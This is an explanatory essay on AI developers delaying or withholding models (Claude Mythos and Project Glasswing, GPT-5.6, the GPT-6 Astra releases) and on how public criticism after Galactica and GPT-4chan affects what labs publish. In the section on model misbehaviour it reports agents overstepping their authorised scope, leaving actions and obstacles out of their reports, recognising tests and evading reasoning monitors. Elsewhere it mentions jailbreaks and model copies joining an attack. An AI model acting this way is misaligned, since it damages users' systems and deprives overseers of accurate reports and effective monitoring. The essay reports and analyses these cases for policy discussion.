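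Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial costs. OpenAI started the race instead, so if an earlier release of Claude would have set off the same race, the delay postponed it by six months at most. When Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, it explained the decision by saying that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, which is an argument from marginal risk.

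OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, the final model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But Microsoft had already put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, where it insulted and threatened some users.

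OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might speed up AI development elsewhere. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce the effect. OpenAI didn't wait that long, so the forecast went untested. OpenAI doubted that a quiet announcement would achieve much when people could try a striking new ability for themselves, as with ChatGPT, which had begun as a low-key "research preview".

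### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic began using it internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and announced on 7 April that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the limited access it gave instead. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access.

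Anthropic held the model back because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

Anthropic planned to use the delay to develop safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests. It would try the safeguards first on a weaker model, where a failure would do less damage. It also offered defenders up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

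In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in what it called the Mythos class, as The Decoder reported. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had waited until stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. He estimated that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Mythos models themselves stayed limited to vetted users. In October, Anthropic replaced the original scheme with three levels of access, with the fewest restrictions for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls.

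A group of Discord users may have gained access to Mythos during the early preview despite the restrictions. The report comes from Propelex (2026), a vendor's blog, which is a weak source for such a serious claim.

### Whether defenders used the time

On 22 May, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

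Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of those were serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

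Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number. Maintainers were still well within the usual 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, they release some fixes without announcing them, and they had too much work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

The first explanation weakened over time. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings in total, and its public record listed 202 as fixed. Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, repeated the count in November. The table uses the figures from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

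| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, according to Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public record | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the 5,276 remaining flaws had a recorded fix, and the number of fixes had risen by 15 in two months. Anthropic said it didn't have enough people to check the findings. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed weren't security flaws, and he confirmed six as minor ones.

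These figures understate what defenders achieved, because they mostly leave out repairs that companies made to their own software. Mozilla alone made 271 repairs, more than the 217 in the public record. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That number comes from a survey of some partners and counts discoveries, not repairs.

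Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its monthly update for October. It had fixed nearly 1,000 in September, which was about ten times the normal number. According to the 23 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft attributed the volume to bug-hunting with language models. Microsoft was a Glasswing partner, but Hackaday doesn't report how many of these flaws Mythos found.

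A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a flaw, reported by an Anthropic employee, that could let an outsider take over some servers. At the end of the month, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (6 November 2026), a researcher observed that someone already seemed to be scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, although Hackaday had seen no mass attacks.

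OpenAI's experience suggests that AI can now find flaws faster than people can repair them. In about ten days in October, an unreleased OpenAI model found 2,300 possible flaws in Linux and produced 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary account full control of a machine. Other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of the same kind in that time.

Defenders made good use of the delay where they owned the code and could pay people to repair it. In May, Anthropic reported that businesses had used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own software. Volunteers with a long queue of reports would gain little from a few more months of exclusive access to a better model unless they also had more people to write and check repairs.

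### How much time withholding buys

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was seven to eight months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Mythos's lead was probably shorter than that, since GLM-5.3 already existed when Anthropic made the comparison.

The table sets this beside other estimates. Amodei's come from his November essay, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays them.

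| Evidence | Approximate lead |
|---|---|
| Time from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 to the first public copy at full size | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the best models over open-weight ones | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Mythos at exploiting flaws | Less than 8 months |
| Amodei's estimate for leading American companies over one another | Rarely more than a few months |
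| Amodei's estimate for American companies over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

These figures measure different things. Epoch AI counts from release dates, so its figure excludes any time a model spent inside a company before release. Success on the institute's test tasks doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The lag between released models may also understate how long a withheld model would stay ahead, because competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

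Defenders' head start begins when they get the model, not when its developer finishes it. Glasswing began six weeks after Mythos Preview entered internal use, although some partners had the model a few weeks earlier. Defenders therefore had about two and a half months if a comparable model without safeguards reached the public four months after that first internal use, or about five and a half if it took seven. Those figures are close to the 12 to 24 weeks that gave the best results in Landolt and colleagues' game.

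Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June did not necessarily end that period, because the model had safeguards against its use for hacking. Attackers who couldn't bypass them would have had to wait for a comparable model without enforceable safeguards, such as an open-weight one.

### Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The next two delays came from the US government. It placed export controls on Fable 5 soon after the release, and Anthropic withdrew the model for roughly 18 days. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that the controls may also have delayed use inside Anthropic but didn't delay development.

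OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the government's request, before a public launch on 9 July. The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* quotes press reports that officials would approve customers one at a time. It suggests that the restrictions were also good marketing, since customers would want a product that the government considered too dangerous for them. Its greater concern is that an authoritarian government could use such pauses to influence what models tell people.

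Delays this short can give officials time to run tests or a company time to adjust its safeguards. They help other defenders much less, because one serious open-source flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. Vetting customers also did nothing about risks inside the company. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that joined the attack on Hugging Face were in internal testing at OpenAI.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but withheld some of its abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Ordinary users get most of the benefits immediately. But the dangerous ability is still in the model, so the protection depends on refusals that users may learn to bypass.

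OpenAI found this problem in its next Astra release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's report that the two new models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse, but Mowshowitz considered the problem only partly solved. Both models met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework.

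### When the model itself misbehaves

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because of how the model itself behaved. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. If asked to tidy one folder, an agent with the first fault might delete files in another. If it also had the second fault, it might leave the deletion out of its report.

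OpenAI halted the release on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns. The next day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade of a less advanced model, and new agents that work continuously for their users, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI therefore withheld one model without slowing its releases in general.

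Several scientists welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a complex systems researcher at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said OpenAI hadn't published enough to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the fault's cause.

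OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after halting its predecessor. According to OpenAI, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, so GPT-6.2 may still be better behaved than the shelved GPT-6.1. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of its poor reporting, and GPT-6.2 did worse on reporting than Astra. Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores should cause concern, because models are getting better at recognising tests and their tasks are getting harder.

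OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI did use the period to change how it trained its models. It had paused training of the most capable ones and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

The two reasons for withholding a model, the risk of misuse and the risk that it exceeds its instructions, call for different policies. When the danger is misuse, a developer can give the model to trustworthy users first, and withholding it becomes harder to justify once criminals can get something similar elsewhere. Neither point applies well to a model that exceeds its instructions, because a well-intentioned hospital or bank could still suffer the damage, and a rival's release of an equally unreliable agent wouldn't make this one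 safer to use.

### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic later restricted its own staff as well as its customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) maintained that AI can be built safely but that developers need to slow down. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

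Many reports treated these measures and the training delay as one. The six-week delay applies only to the next model's pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The pause on releases will last until the classifiers improve, and Anthropic has not announced an end date. Anthropic had released models until shortly before the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

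Anthropic reported moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixing over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That shows effort, but not yet that the next model will be safer. The company also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Safety work is exempt. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Unlike a delay in public release, such a rule would slow internal use.

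Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check the new one. It added that the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month. The author still believed the schedule had changed in some way, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including staff from METR, may be able to check more than the public can.

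The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day.

### What a comparison would require

Garrity told Poireault's readers that criminals were exploiting almost none of the flaws Glasswing was credited with finding, and he took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. But as with GPT-2, the lack of visible misuse could also mean that the delay worked or that victims hadn't noticed the attacks. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have done with Mythos Preview in April.

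Comparing withheld models with released ones also wouldn't show whether delays help. Developers tend to withhold the models that worry them most, so more harm could follow the withheld models even if every delay had helped. And the public hears mainly about the cases that companies choose to announce.

The effect on rivals is just as hard to isolate. Amodei argues that job applicants and customers reward responsible practices, which leads other companies to adopt them. After Glasswing, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, but the government had asked it to. OpenAI also restricted what GPT-6 Astra would do, but its own test results were reason enough for that.

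Developers could run a better test of limited access. If 150 organisations qualified for a restricted model and the developer could admit only half of them at once, it could choose the first 75 at random and admit the rest two months later. Researchers could then measure how much early access helps defenders by comparing how quickly the two groups repaired serious flaws and how many break-ins they suffered. The test still wouldn't show the effect of a public release, because attackers would have the same tools against both groups.

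## What public criticism does to labs' decisions to publish

Most decisions to release or withhold a model break no law, so public criticism is often the only penalty for a bad decision. AI researchers disagree about whether this criticism makes developers more careful or just more secretive.

Objections to public shaming mostly concern relatively harmless work. If critics drive a flawed model offline, outsiders lose the chance to study its flaws. Critics can also punish only the mistakes they see, which puts companies that publish their work at a disadvantage to those that make the same mistakes in private. Other companies notice this and learn to keep their work private. The AI blogger Bouchard made part of this case in 2022, arguing that people should treat new models like students and let them improve "without fear of being shut down or canceled".

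The opposing view is that criticism is the only sanction available where no rule applies. A norm against careless releases has little effect if nobody objects when a developer breaks it, and a young field has to work out its norms by arguing about particular cases.

The more harshly critics treat admitted faults compared with concealed ones, the more reason a company has to keep its model's faults secret. Suppose a company knows of a fault in its model. If it publishes the fault, criticism damages its reputation by an amount D. If it keeps quiet, somebody may still find the fault, with probability q, and the damage is then C, which includes anger at the concealment. A company that cares only about its reputation will publish when D < q × C. With D = 2 and C = 5, it will publish if the chance of discovery is above 40%. A popular public demo makes discovery almost certain. If only the company's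 staff use the model, the chance might be 10%, and C would have to be above 20 for the company to publish.

### Galactica's three days online

The most often cited case is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta put online on 15 November 2022. A team of about eight people had trained it on a curated collection of scientific material, including 48 million papers, so that researchers could ask it about the literature instead of searching. The team had also agreed with Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, to build a writing assistant. *Galactica* (2022) reports that the model scored 20.4% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 8.8% for Google's PaLM, which had more than four times as many parameters.

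Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced that Galactica would turn a prompt into a paper with "relevant references, formulas, and everything". Scientists who tried the demo soon found that many of the references were invented, and that some attached real researchers' names to papers that didn't exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it and reported that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", as quoted by Vice. He feared an era of "deep scientific fakes". Other testers got the model to produce racist articles, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022).

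The filters Meta added as a precaution blocked all results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", so critics could also accuse the company of leaving out whole fields of research.

Meta took the demo down on 17 November. LeCun tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Taylor, who led the project, later partly explained the false citations. For the demo, the team had raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks something other than the likeliest next word. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right reference a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40%. At a temperature of zero it always picks the right one, but at 0.7, the value Taylor's team used, it picks the wrong one about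 36% of the time.

Taylor thought the criticism was overblown but admitted mistakes. In a comment that Willison (2023) reproduced, he wrote that the team was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks", trusting that four on-screen warnings about made-up content would be enough. The team had foreseen the likely criticisms but lost sight of them under the workload. The demo was partly meant to find out what scientists would ask such a model, which is the kind of thing supporters of early release hope to learn.

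### Why ChatGPT fared better

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 13 days after Galactica's demo closed. Like Galactica, ChatGPT gave confident false answers, which OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. It still reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, according to VentureBeat (2023). This part of the story best supports people who object to shaming, because the two models had a similar fault and public criticism drove only one of them offline.

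But the two releases differed in other ways. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, whereas Galactica was a base model. OpenAI offered a general chatbot, while Meta had promoted Galactica as a tool for science, where a false reference defeats the purpose. The Next Web's main objection was that language models are unfit for any task where accuracy matters. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less often than other models, but that people had expected a product and Meta had released a research project.

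Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, suggested that a more trusted company than Meta would have had more leeway. His example was Stability AI, which had released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and met little criticism. Ng thought it fair to hold a large company with Meta's record to a higher standard. He wanted less vitriol towards the researchers, but would also have preferred a more thorough assessment before the demo, perhaps with a limited-access trial.

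The table compares four releases from 2022.

| Release | What the developer made available | Early reaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, June | Weights and a public demo of a model trained on hateful posts | Public condemnation by hundreds of researchers |
| Stable Diffusion, August | Weights of an image generator, with few safeguards | Little criticism |
| Galactica, November | Weights and a public demo | Outcry, and the demo closed within three days |
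| ChatGPT, November | A service on OpenAI's own servers | Rapid popularity, despite known faults |

Ng wrote that Stable Diffusion had so far caused little harm, but within a few years people were using open image models to make sexual images of real women and children. Stable Diffusion attracted little criticism, yet it turned out to matter far more than a demo that invented references. Critics in 2022 reacted to faults they could see within an hour of trying a model, and Stable Diffusion's worst effects took longer to appear. Criticism may still be useful as a sanction, but it was a poor guide to which releases were dangerous.

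### What Meta did next

Galactica's withdrawal reduced outsiders' access less than it first appears. Meta closed the demo but left the model available to researchers, and Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted later that month in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that anyone could still use the code. Only people without the skill or hardware to run the model themselves lost access. At two bytes per parameter, the largest version took up about 240 gigabytes, several times the memory of a single data-centre chip at the time.

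It is also uncertain how large a part criticism played in the withdrawal. LeCun implied in his tweet that criticism caused it, and Pineau said Meta wanted to avoid misleading people. Taylor told Lambert that there was more to the story, that the true reasons would astonish people, and that he wasn't sure he could discuss them.

The best evidence that criticism made Meta more secretive comes from its next major model, Llama, which it released in February 2023 only to researchers who filled in a form. When someone asked why, LeCun, a senior scientist at Meta, replied that the last time the company had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face".

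His explanation is incomplete. Meta had already asked researchers to apply for access to OPT-175B, its largest language model, in May 2022, six months before Galactica. Earlier criticism hadn't made the company cautious, either. Its BlenderBot chatbot made offensive and false statements in public in August 2022, and Meta still opened Galactica to everyone three months later. The restriction on Llama was also brief. Someone leaked the weights within about a week, and Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July 2023. If the reaction to Galactica did push Meta towards secrecy, the effect on its releases lasted only months.

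Meta also learned from the criticism. Pineau said that the company should have published a guide to responsible use with Galactica, "which we've learned to do", and that today she would manage the release more carefully. Defenders of criticism expect norms to form in this way.

### GPT-4chan and a condemnation signed by researchers

Five months before Galactica, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released a model that was meant to be offensive. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on more than three million threads from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where users often post racist and antisemitic messages. He then used the model to run bots that posted over 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. He also published the weights on Hugging Face, where people downloaded them more than 1,400 times.

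On 21 June two Stanford professors, Percy Liang and Rob Reich, circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and 360 people had signed it by 5 July. The statement acknowledged that the field had no agreed norms for releasing such models, but argued that researchers should still condemn clearly irresponsible conduct. People who generally favoured openness also signed, including Pineau, who later had to defend Galactica, and Arvind Narayanan, who opposes keeping powerful models in a few hands.

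Kilcher argued from marginal risk, saying that existing models could do anything his could, and asked for "an actual, concrete instance of 'harm'" (Fortune, 2022). The Gradient replied that his model was ready-made for producing hate speech, which saved an abuser the work of building one. It added that a few days without a documented victim proved little, as would be the case with a newly published malware kit. It accepted that the model could help researchers who study hate speech, but pointed out that Kilcher could have sent it to them on request.

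The two cases differ in purpose. Meta's team was trying to build an accurate tool and failed, while Kilcher's bots wrote the kind of message he had trained them to write, to people who had not agreed to take part. The more useful difference is in how a developer could have avoided the criticism. The statement accepted that someone might have a good reason to train a model on hateful text, such as detecting it, but objected to posting the results deceptively. Another researcher could meet that objection without hiding anything. Much of the criticism of Galactica was for showing the public a flawed model at all, and the surest way to avoid such criticism is to keep flawed models private.

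The criticism of GPT-4chan also changed how people could share models. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site's tool for restricting access to a model wasn't ready. After the complaints, Hugging Face's engineers rushed out a first version, and the site soon disabled access to the model altogether. Copies were already circulating elsewhere, so this did little to contain GPT-4chan. But the tool gave later developers an option between publishing a model to everyone and not sharing it.

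Some researchers agreed with the critics about the model but disliked their method. Dustin Tran of Google Brain opposed the unrestricted deployment but thought that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the AI safety researcher who had first raised the alarm, received transphobic abuse as a result, which Kilcher condemned. Criticism is a weak deterrent for someone who benefits from the attention, and Kilcher's video about the project became his fifth most viewed.

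### The charge that withholding is marketing

Developers also face criticism when they hold a model back. The EFF attacked how OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and a more cynical complaint has since become common, that companies call a model too dangerous to release in order to make it sound impressive.

The charge came up again in November 2026, after Mills reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees doubted whether their companies' best internal models could be released safely. The Chinese business news service Yicai asked whether this was a warning or marketing, and noted that some people saw such talk as a boast that AI companies keep repeating. It suggested that the companies could do more to rebuild trust by showing how they assess risks than by issuing more warnings.

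A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive doesn't show whether the warning is true. It helps to ask what the company gives up by making the claim and whether anyone can check it. Anthropic probably lost part of its lead by withholding Claude Mythos Preview, although that estimate is Amodei's own. Outsiders could also examine some of the software flaws the model found, as Stenberg did for cURL. The public learns more from such checks than from arguments about Anthropic's motives.

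The November report is harder to check because Mills's sources are anonymous. But some of what they said was unflattering to their employers. According to Business Today, some employees feared that executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety, and a marketing department is unlikely to want to spread that claim. Still, employees who own shares may gain if investors come to believe that the company's models are extraordinarily powerful.

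A company that expects criticism for releasing a flawed model, and more for announcing that it has withheld one, can avoid both by withholding the model and saying nothing. Critics who want companies to explain their decisions therefore need to treat a detailed, checkable account of a danger more kindly than a boast.

### Secrecy for commercial reasons

Shaming would matter most if it discouraged companies from publishing the faults they find in their models. This is hard to observe, because a company that suppresses a finding seldom reveals that it did. OpenAI still published unflattering test results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so criticism hasn't stopped disclosure altogether. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what else it might have published if there had been less criticism.

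Companies also have strong commercial reasons for secrecy that predate the outcry over Galactica. OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private since 2020. A researcher who examined nine language models of GPT-3's type in 2022 found that the developers of five had not released their training code, and that only one group had released its full dataset. Fear of bad publicity was only one of several apparent reasons for withholding. Others included protecting valuable intellectual property and preventing misuse, which Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had all cited.

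The same developers almost always published technical details, such as the model's size, structure and training settings. The researcher thought they did so because details make results more credible and help a company recruit scientists who want to publish. But the researcher's best guess was that publishing all the training settings for a model like GPT-3 saves an imitator 8% of the computing cost (plausibly 1% to 20%), or about $440,000.

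Labs' decisions about what to publish often followed their business models. Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model, a step that encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips, but kept the trained model private. AI21 Labs sold access to its models, so it kept the weights private and let new customers try the service free. But Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said that ethical concerns were the most important reason for not releasing LaMDA, and that her managers were sincerely worried.

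Some groups also published in response to secrecy. Meta released OPT-175B, and an international research collaboration released BLOOM, partly because they thought restricted access was holding back research. Outsiders with few resources suffer most when large companies stop sharing. One researcher estimates that having GPT-3's training code would have saved Meta only about two weeks on its own version, but would have saved about two months for EleutherAI, a group whose contributors mostly worked part-time.

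The researcher was 70% confident that in each coming year the three leading developers would, on average, publish less openly than they did in 2022. Two later decisions fitted that forecast. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size or training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind was most reluctant to publish ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Reluctance to publish unflattering results is close to what opponents of shaming fear, although a company may worry about losing customers as much as about being shamed.

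The evidence that shaming makes labs more secretive is therefore weak. It consists mainly of LeCun's explanation for one restriction, which Meta soon relaxed. The commercial explanation covers more companies and more years. If it is right, labs would have been secretive about much of the same work even if nobody had criticised Galactica. But the commercial explanation also relies largely on what companies and their former employees say about their motives.

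### Criticism and standards agreed in advance

Developers could rely less on public outcry if they agreed beforehand on how to decide what to publish. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues draw on the rules that biologists, computer security researchers and nuclear scientists use for sharing dangerous information. They recommend that each lab have a review board with members from its safety and security teams, and that staff complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before they publish a finding or share a model. They also recommend that labs store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives and decide later who may see them. A time stamp could prove who made a discovery first, which would remove one reason to publish in a hurry.

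This kind of review could have helped Galactica's team, who knew what could go wrong but forgot it in the rush. The board that Wasil and colleagues propose is meant for catastrophic risks, so it might have approved a model that invents references. But a simpler checklist could have included checking whether the citations were real. The team could then have lowered the model's temperature or started with a limited-access trial like the one Ng suggested.

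Under a standard, a developer gets credit for following the procedure even if its model later proves embarrassing, whereas public criticism favors whatever looks good, which may be careful work, a trusted brand or silence. If a standard requires every developer to publish the same test results, a company that admits a fault no longer stands out, and readers can compare its results with its competitors', so disclosure does it less harm. But a company can complete a questionnaire without thinking hard about the answers, particularly if only its own staff read them.

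Public criticism and formal rules also reach different people. A lab's review board covers only that lab, and the common limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed would at first cover only the companies that agreed to them. Kilcher worked alone and had no board to consult. Hugging Face's rules did reach him, but only after his model had been downloaded more than a thousand times. Criticism can reach anyone who cares what colleagues, customers or employers think, without waiting for an agreement, but it can't reach an anonymous developer or a model that nobody outside the company knows about. An auditor with access to internal models could find faults that public critics never see, and the greater chance of discovery would give labs more reason to be honest.
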